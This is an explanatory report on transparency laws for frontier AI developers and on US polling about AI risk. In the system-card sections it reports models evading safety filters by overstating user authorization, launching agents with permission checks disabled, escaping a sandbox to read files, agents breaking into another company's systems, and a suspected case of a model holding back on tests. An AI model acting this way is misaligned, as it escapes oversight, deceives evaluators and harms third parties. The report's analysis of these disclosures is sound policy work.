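# Public understanding of AI risk and transparency requirements for AI developers

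## The argument for transparency and the terms it uses

Transparency requirements for AI developers legally oblige the companies that build the most capable AI systems to disclose how they test those systems, what dangers they have found and what they do about them. California passed such a law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Supporters of these laws point out that the companies hold much of the technical expertise and most of the first-hand evidence about their systems, while voters, legislators and regulators must decide what to permit with far less of both. They claim that this gap makes serious harm more likely, and that laws requiring developers to disclose their practices and secure their systems would reduce the danger.

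The laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US statutes define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Legislators want to prevent catastrophic harm, which California's law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Such harm could result from people misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not promptly stop it.

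### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Anyone with an account can test a model once a company releases it, but before then outsiders can test it only by invitation. Meanwhile, developers use their models in-house, which is called internal deployment, and they release some of these models late or never.

Research on AI itself is one such use. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate refers to an internal model and not to the one Anthropic released that month. Anthropic had addressed the same question in September in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, limits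 and safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. Both statements may be true, since they concern different models and 1.9 is less than 2, but the data that would settle how they fit together are internal to Anthropic.

Developers also learn of incidents and security failures that leave no public trace. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. In a short section on internal deployment in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that the incident revealed vulnerabilities, but doesn't list them. It also describes encrypting its checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. Checkpoints contain the model's weights, the numbers that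 make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

OpenAI also knows more about its plans than readers do. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement in November that it was beginning to prepare for models that cross its highest threshold for biological danger. Readers know that preparation has begun, but the company also knows what it has in training and how the early results look.

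Developers do not fully understand their own models either, so disclosure can pass on only what they have found out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card six days after publishing it, stating that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

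### What a system card contains

A system card applies the rules in a developer's safety framework, the document that sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. California's law calls such a document a "frontier AI framework". The law also requires a "transparency report", and a system card can serve as one.

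Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is a useful example, although it predates the upgrades to both models announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from risk assessments under the framework to the model's welfare.

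Its core is a set of risk ratings. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rates the risk from automated AI research as low. On alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend, Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

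Some of the contents are unflattering and would have been hard for an outsider to discover. Monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. An outside testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity but still reported it. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

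The section on training omits the quantity of data and computing, although the amount of computing determines whether several of the US laws cover a model. Anthropic describes the data only as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. It ran most of the tests itself, against thresholds it set itself. It refers readers to a separate risk report, linked in redacted form, for its reasoning on alignment. Anthropic puts the cases of evaded filters and disabled checks at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but the summary doesn't give the total number of completions, which makes the figure hard to use. The upper limit would be 100 cases if there were a million completions and 100,000 if there were a billion.

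Other cards differ in form and depth. OpenAI describes Astra's training data in one sentence, but it keeps a public log of changes to the card. On September 22 it recorded there that it had corrected a set of health scores after finding a misconfigured test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections on internal deployment and on the model's capacity to improve AI systems. Companies differed more a year earlier, when Google issued a brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic issued a 150-page document for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that both companies mentioned tests without publishing the results.

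Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the frameworks behind them, and observed that the evidence that matters most for a decision can remain inside the developer even as it publishes more documentation. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, credits five companies with fuller frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but finds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

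### Three arrangements under one name

A system card discloses information to the public, which is one form of transparency. Anyone can read it, quote it and compare it with last year's, but the developer chooses the words. According to thezvi, OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement on the day it launched GPT-6.2. He paraphrases the earlier version as "this is coming" and says the new one presented it as a possibility for some future day. A developer also has good reason to keep certain details out of a public document.

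Software flaws are the clearest case for delaying full publication. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw allowed a malicious app to reach private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. These flaws are now going through responsible disclosure, the custom of telling the software's maker first so that it can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. Publishing the full details on the first day would have helped attackers.

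Similarly, developers can report confidentially to a regulator, which can receive and act on details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", as defined by statute, to the state. Voters learn little from such reports unless the regulator publishes something about them, so confidential reporting could inform the regulator without improving public understanding.

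In an inspection, an outsider checks for itself instead of relying on the developer's account. It may run its own tests on a model the developer provides, or carry out a third-party audit, which examines a developer's claims or practices. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and a group called Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security. Such access has conditions. For example, thezvi notes that METR worked with an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

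Outside inspection can also reveal disagreement about a model that the developer's own tests would not show. According to thezvi's reading of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's tests of biological capability showed very little progress over the previous model. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and SecureBio, another, found a mixture of gains and losses. He conjectures that the model recognized some of the tests and held back.

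Laws can combine these arrangements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer with twelve co-authors, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. One author has since joined Anthropic and another now works for California's emergency services office, a sign that few people have the relevant expertise.

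### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for disclosure and security laws rests on five claims:

1. The public knows too little about AI risk.
2. A better informed public would produce stronger safeguards.
3. Secrecy and weak security raise the likelihood or the severity of harm.
4. Law can bring out the missing information in a form that can be trusted.
5. Disclosure changes what developers do.

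These claims support two separate routes to safety. In the first, voters learn of a danger and press legislators to act. In the second, a developer changes its practices after a regulator, auditor or business customer sees the information, or does so beforehand because it expects scrutiny. Ziosi and her co-authors rely mainly on a version of the second. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait, and they see disclosure as a way to give policymakers better evidence. If public opinion had no effect on AI policy, the first route would fail but the second could still work. Both routes need trustworthy information, and neither is much use if secrecy and poor security do no harm.

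The claim about harm concerns its likelihood or severity, and one can change without the other. To use invented figures, suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that an AI agent escapes its developer's controls and begins to damage other companies' systems. If nobody warns those companies, the agent runs for ten days and does $2 billion of damage. If the developer has to warn them within a day, they disconnect the affected systems and the damage stops at $200 million. The warning leaves the chance of an escape at 1% but cuts the expected loss from $20 million a year to $2 million. A stronger sandbox would instead lower the chance of an escape without reducing the damage from any escape that did occur.

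Which of the two has changed depends partly on which event one counts. With the warning, the hypothetical incident falls below California's $1 billion threshold, so a catastrophe has become less likely even though an escape has not. Claims that transparency "reduces risk" are easier to test when they specify the event.

All five premises are at least partly empirical. Surveys can measure what people know about AI risk, but saying they know "too little" also requires a standard, such as knowing enough to judge a proposed law. Evidence that most people already meet that standard would count against the premise. So would evidence that their views don't change when they learn more, because the missing knowledge would then make no practical difference.

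The claim that an informed public would produce stronger safeguards is causal, and showing that people worry about AI is not enough to establish it. It could fail because AI has low issue salience, meaning that voters give it little weight relative to other issues, even if they say they are worried about it when asked. Public pressure might also succeed in one place and lose its effect in another, for instance if it leads to state laws that a federal law then overrides, which is called preemption. Strong and lasting public concern with no effect on legislation would be evidence against the claim.

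AI catastrophes are too rare to compare how often they happen under secrecy and under openness, so evidence for the premise about harm has to come from smaller incidents, other industries and formal models. Secrecy and weak security need separate tests, because a company can be both secretive and well defended. Incidents in which earlier disclosure would have changed nothing, or in which disclosure helped an attacker, would weaken the case against secrecy. The case for security duties would be weaker if the required measures failed to stop the thefts and escapes that actually occur.

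The argument for transparency assumes that law can bring out trustworthy information. Whether it can depends partly on what a statute requires a company to reveal and who may check it, and partly on what happens in practice. Vague filings, heavy redaction or undetected false statements would all count against this assumption. So would models that behaved differently whenever they recognized a test, since an honest report could then mislead.

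The natural way to test the claim that disclosure changes conduct is to compare developers before and after a disclosure duty takes effect, or to compare companies the duty covers with companies it doesn't. Finding no difference would be evidence against the claim, and so would a change for the worse, such as a company testing less so that it has less to report. A single document rarely settles the question. For example, Anthropic reported a worse alignment rating in September and released the model with that rating, but a reader of the card cannot tell whether the prospect of publication changed any decision.

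## What the public believes and knows about AI risk

People who call the public unaware of AI risk may mean that voters haven't heard of it, that they aren't worried about it, that they don't know how AI systems and the companies behind them work, or that they care more about other issues. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a person may worry a great deal about AI without understanding how it works, and an engineer who understands it well may still vote based on housing prices. Pollsters have measured attention and worry many times, mostly in the United States, but have tested knowledge much less often.

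### Having heard of AI and its dangers

Almost all American adults have heard of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 US adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, ran in February 2026. In the survey, 48% said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and another 48% said "a little".

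People who don't use AI have heard the least about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents two University of Pennsylvania surveys of largely the same people, conducted in February–March and June–July. In the second survey, of 1,320 adults, 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. That share was 91% among heavy users and 53% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month.

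The closest measure of how many people have heard about AI's dangers, rather than just about AI, comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed online on September 20, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, so the true share is probably lower. Some could also have followed the story without learning what the companies were afraid of.

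Pew also asked respondents to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 4% gave a negative view of AI instead of a technology. Since Pew asked for a technology and not a danger, these answers don't measure how many people think about catastrophe. They suggest that many respondents have a chatbot in mind when a pollster asks about "AI", whereas the incidents of 2026 involved agents that broke into computer systems.

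### How worried people are

Pew has the longest series on worry about AI. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed on June 22–28, 2026. In that survey, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

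The total stayed flat because concern rose in some age groups and fell in others. The share who were more concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The phrase "in daily life" also invites people to think about their jobs and privacy. Someone worried about rogue AI and someone who dislikes automated customer service would both choose "more concerned".

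Four polls in September and October 2026, after the Hugging Face incident of July, came closer to measuring concern about catastrophic risk. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives no percentages but reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using models to harm others. Most adults therefore worry about each of the dangers that legislators have in mind, misuse and loss of control, when a pollster describes them.

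The Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken in the same week, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. It also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. A few days later, on September 24–28, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, surveyed 2,140 adults. Boston 25 News reported that 64% considered AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

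Few people would disagree that AI should stay under human control, so a high figure was likely. But respondents did distinguish between goals. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. About as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed, brought up *The Terminator* but said that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

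ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked about specific dangers of AI in a survey of 2,545 adults on October 9–13. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% rated the hacking of secure computer systems a "high risk", the largest share for any danger. The elimination of many jobs followed at 65%, then people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and rising economic inequality (54%). Human extinction came last at 33%, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans rating it a high risk.

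Large majorities worry about AI, but they worry most about familiar harms. One of these, hacking, is also a way AI could cause a catastrophe.

### How wording changes the answer

About six in ten Americans agree that AI could endanger humanity when pollsters ask them. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported in May that 61% believed AI could threaten civilization. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 used different wording. Government Technology reports that 58% of respondents feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind", while 20% disagreed. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the poll sampled 4,446 adults and had a margin of error of 1.5 points.

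Other questions about the same danger produce much lower numbers. Only 33% called extinction a "high risk" in the ABC list. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans in 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, just 4% picked AI.

These results are compatible because the questions measure different beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% from AI and 5% from nuclear war would agree that AI *could* threaten humankind, might not call that chance "high", and would name nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction. If everyone in a country held these views, 100% would say that AI could threaten humankind and 0% would name it as the most likely cause of extinction.

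The questions also differ in content. A risk to "the future of humankind" includes outcomes short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilization. "High risk" could refer to how likely an event is or how bad it would be. The Straits Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade. Someone who accepted a 10% chance could reasonably call the risk high while still expecting humanity to survive the decade.

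Some evidence suggests that people don't treat "high risk" as an estimate of probability. In the ABC poll, just 34% saw a "big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. Only 20% saw a big chance of it making people more productive. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of adults in Pew's February survey said chatbots already helped their own productivity. Some of ABC's respondents were probably using the scale to express a general verdict on AI. The 33% is therefore better evidence of how many people regard extinction as a serious concern than of how likely they think it is.

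The answer options have an equally large effect on responses to the simplest question, whether AI is good or bad overall. In the annual Gallup and Bentley University survey reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), people could answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, whereas almost nobody took a middle position on ABC's question. The table below compares five polls from 2026.

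| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Equal, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| Bentley-Gallup | 2026 | More harm or more good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | September | Impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
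| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

In four of the polls, the negative share is 39% or 40%. The higher negative share in the ABC poll more likely reflects its missing middle option than a sharp turn against AI in October. Most people who would have chosen a middle option appear to have answered positively instead, since the positive share is 24 points higher than in any other poll and the negative share only 17 points higher.

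Questions that force a trade-off can also mislead. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. In the same week, CBS and YouGov found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently want both, and choose safety when forced to choose. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) shows a similar overlap: 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These add up to 121.2%, so at least 21.2% of respondents must have agreed with both.

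### Opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 was a natural test of whether alarming news changes what people think. The Hugging Face incident took place in July, OpenAI and others published details in August, and by September the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Opinion on the speed of AI development hardly moved between February, when Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and late September, when AP-NORC found 64%. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three answers. If AP-NORC had offered a "not sure" option, its figure might well have been lower than Pew's, but either way there is no sign of a jump.

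Demand for regulation was just as steady. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, which ended just before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In October, an ABC poll found that two-thirds thought the federal government was not doing enough. The share was 80% among Democrats in both polls, while among Republicans it was 58% in the first and 54% in the second. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March, but the change is no larger than the poll's margin of error.

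Other opinions changed a good deal over the same year or so. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Because 1,241 people took part in both surveys, Annenberg could also compare each person's two answers, which gave nearly the same result. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* describes an AP-NORC poll with the University of Chicago, which found that the share of people highly concerned about AI's environmental impact had risen from 41% to 53% in a year.

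More people also expected AI to cut jobs. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, months before the Hugging Face incident. In that poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, up 14 points from a year before, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points.

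People seem to have changed their minds mainly about effects of AI that they could see or expected to feel, such as a nearby construction site or a threat to their work. The incidents may have had less effect because so many people were already worried. If someone agreed in 2025 that AI could endanger humankind, a yes-or-no question can't show whether she held that view more strongly in 2026. Measures of emotion might show such a change. The National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey series led by Rutgers University, found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The survey doesn't isolate the reason, and job losses or data centers could explain the increase just as well as safety concerns.

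### What people know about the systems and the companies

Most Americans think they understand AI. Gallup found that 70% considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it, up from 64% in 2024. In Rutgers' July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works.

For Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked respondents whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%. People who used AI every day scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor, concluded that using AI raises people's confidence much faster than it raises their knowledge.

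The meaning of a 48% score depends on the question format. If respondents had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", random guessing would average 50%, so the public as a whole did no better than chance. If they could answer "not sure" and that counted as wrong, the same score would indicate some knowledge. The sample also came from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population. Such a panel probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with technology, so the score is more likely to overstate the public's knowledge than to understate it.

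*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a survey that asked what an AI chatbot does when it answers a prompt. Only 28% chose the answer counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human wrote each answer. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

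The question is a little unfair to the people who chose the database. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so users who have seen this have some reason to say that chatbots look things up. Predicting the next word is also an incomplete description of chatbots, because developers train them further after they learn to do it. But the belief that chatbots follow a script is wrong, and it matters for how people think about risk. If a company had written every response in advance, it would know everything its product could say and could remove a dangerous answer by deleting a line. People who believe this will find it hard to see why developers have to test their own models to discover what they can do.

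The public may know even less about the companies. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. People who haven't heard of Claude are unlikely to know about the system cards that Anthropic publishes for it. Even people who recognize a product's name may not know that its developer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, or that it uses models internally before release.

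Asking people whether they know what developers must disclose and what they already publish would be the most relevant test of the argument about transparency, but neither the Rutgers summary nor Mishra's account reports such a question. Rutgers did ask what people want disclosed. About three-quarters said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, companies when it makes decisions about customers, and schools when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. But those are rules for organizations that use AI on people, and they would reveal nothing about the dangers of a frontier model.

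People still readily judge whether AI is regulated enough. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. But when Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a question that bears directly on preemption, 33% were unsure, while 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states. People who answer "too little" may often be expressing distrust of AI companies or of the government, which they can feel without knowing any of the statutes.

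Party loyalty is another hint that general attitudes toward AI don't rest on technical knowledge. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall level remained at 46%. A change in which politicians champion the industry could easily have moved the parties in opposite directions, but nothing about how the systems work would have. Support for strict regulation differed little by party, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

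Familiarity with AI and worry about it are not related in a simple way. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't recently used AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Yet adults under 30 had heard more about AI than any other age group and were also the most likely to expect a negative impact. Rutgers found that daily users were about as likely to be worried (48%) as the whole population (50%). Surveys of this kind can't establish what people would think if they knew more. That takes an experiment that gives information to some people but not others.

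### How much the issue weighs with people

A pollster who asks only about AI can't find out how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Fox News reports that 40% of voters thought it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it very urgent, but those voters had no chance to say that something else was more urgent. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, or have people rank AI against issues like inflation and health care. None of the figures above comes from either type of question, so they don't measure the salience of AI risk.

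Worry about AI is a poor guide to whether people think regulation is urgent. Younger adults were more negative about AI than older adults in the Annenberg, Gallup and ABC polls, but in the Fox poll, 69% of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Young people may have less faith that regulation would help, or more pressing things to worry about.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people don't just invent their opinions about AI on the spot. Annenberg compared each person's answers in the spring and summer, and found a correlation of 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If people had no real opinion and answered at random each time, the correlation would have been close to zero. People can still hold stable opinions that are unimportant to them, and judging whether concern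 about AI is strong enough to affect votes requires evidence on elections and legislation.

### Experts and other countries

Comparing the public's views with those of experts can help show whether the public's worry comes from ignorance. Pew asked both groups the same questions in 2024. Among people whose work or research concerned AI, 56% expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with 56% of the experts and 58% of the public more worried that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

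The experts' optimism should be discounted somewhat, since people who expect a technology to do good are more likely to make a career of it, but experts may also know about benefits that the public hasn't noticed. Experts disagree so much about catastrophic risk that the public's views can't be judged right or wrong against theirs. Hubinger, who works at a frontier developer, estimates the risk at more than 10%. An ordinary person who calls extinction a high risk may have got that view from a film, but not everyone who builds these systems would disagree with her.

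Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In a 25-country survey from the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The United States was among the most concerned countries, at 50%, and South Korea was the least concerned, at 16%. South Koreans are familiar with advanced technology, so knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. Trust in government and in companies could explain part of it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly.

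### In what sense the public is unaware

Most Americans have heard of AI and are worried about it, so a campaign meant only to alarm them would tell most of them what they already believe. There is reasonable evidence that they don't understand how AI systems work, but it comes from two tests, one of which was a single question where the answer marked correct is debatable. Most people very likely also don't know what frontier developers test, find and publish, but this is an inference from how many have never heard of some of the leading products, not a measurement.

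A voter can reasonably want closer supervision of AI companies without knowing how a language model works, just as she can support aviation safety rules without understanding lift. Judging a particular bill takes more specific knowledge. To tell whether a disclosure law would add anything, for example, she would have to know what companies already publish and what they leave out. The first premise is therefore strongest as a claim about this kind of knowledge, which developers' secrecy limits for experts as well as the public.

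## Whether public concern changes policy

For public knowledge to make AI safer, people must first learn about a danger and worry about it enough, relative to other issues, to vote, complain or quit a job over it. Legislators must then pass a law, or companies must change what they do, because they fear losing votes, customers or staff. Any of these steps can fail. People may not believe a warning, or may believe it but still vote based on gas prices. Legislators may pass a law that addresses a different problem, or the president may veto a relevant bill.

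Political scientists have mostly studied how public opinion affects law. In a 2003 review of research, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, Paul Burstein concluded that opinion has a substantial effect, and a larger one on salient issues. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and law on 39 state policies. States were more likely to have a policy if their residents supported it, but law matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page accounted for the wishes of the wealthy and of organized interests, and found that average citizens had little or no influence. But average and wealthy citizens often want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes a law followed.

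A legislator can lose votes by backing a popular law if the issue is more salient to its opponents than to its supporters. Suppose 70% of voters in a district favor a law on AI testing and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10% of the opponents. A legislator who backs the law gains 1.4% of the electorate and loses 3%, which gives her a reason to vote no.

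### Whether information changes minds

Hearing the case for catastrophic risk seems to make people more worried, at least in the short term. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

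Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys, and their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That exaggerates the change, because 61% of them gave the same answer both times. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more:

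| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's estimates did not differ significantly by familiarity, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others already knew, or they may have overreacted to a forceful first account. There were only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers, and that is too few to show which explanation is right.

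The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who also co-wrote the study. The survey did not measure whether anyone later voted differently or wrote to a legislator.

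Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided several of these problems by randomly assigning people to see different information. Their article *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments tested the common complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms it already causes, such as bias. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

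These experiments are good evidence that worry about one danger of AI doesn't crowd out worry about another. But legislatures have limited time, so a bill on one danger can still displace a bill on another. People's reactions to a headline in a survey are also weak evidence of what they will care about when they vote months later.

### AI in the midterm elections

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first big test of whether concern about AI affects votes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, splits that figure into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major".

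Voters could presumably call several issues crucial, so the 56% doesn't show how the issues ranked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted mostly for Republican candidates. Since the Republican president was the industry's most prominent supporter, party evidently mattered more to many of them than data centers did.

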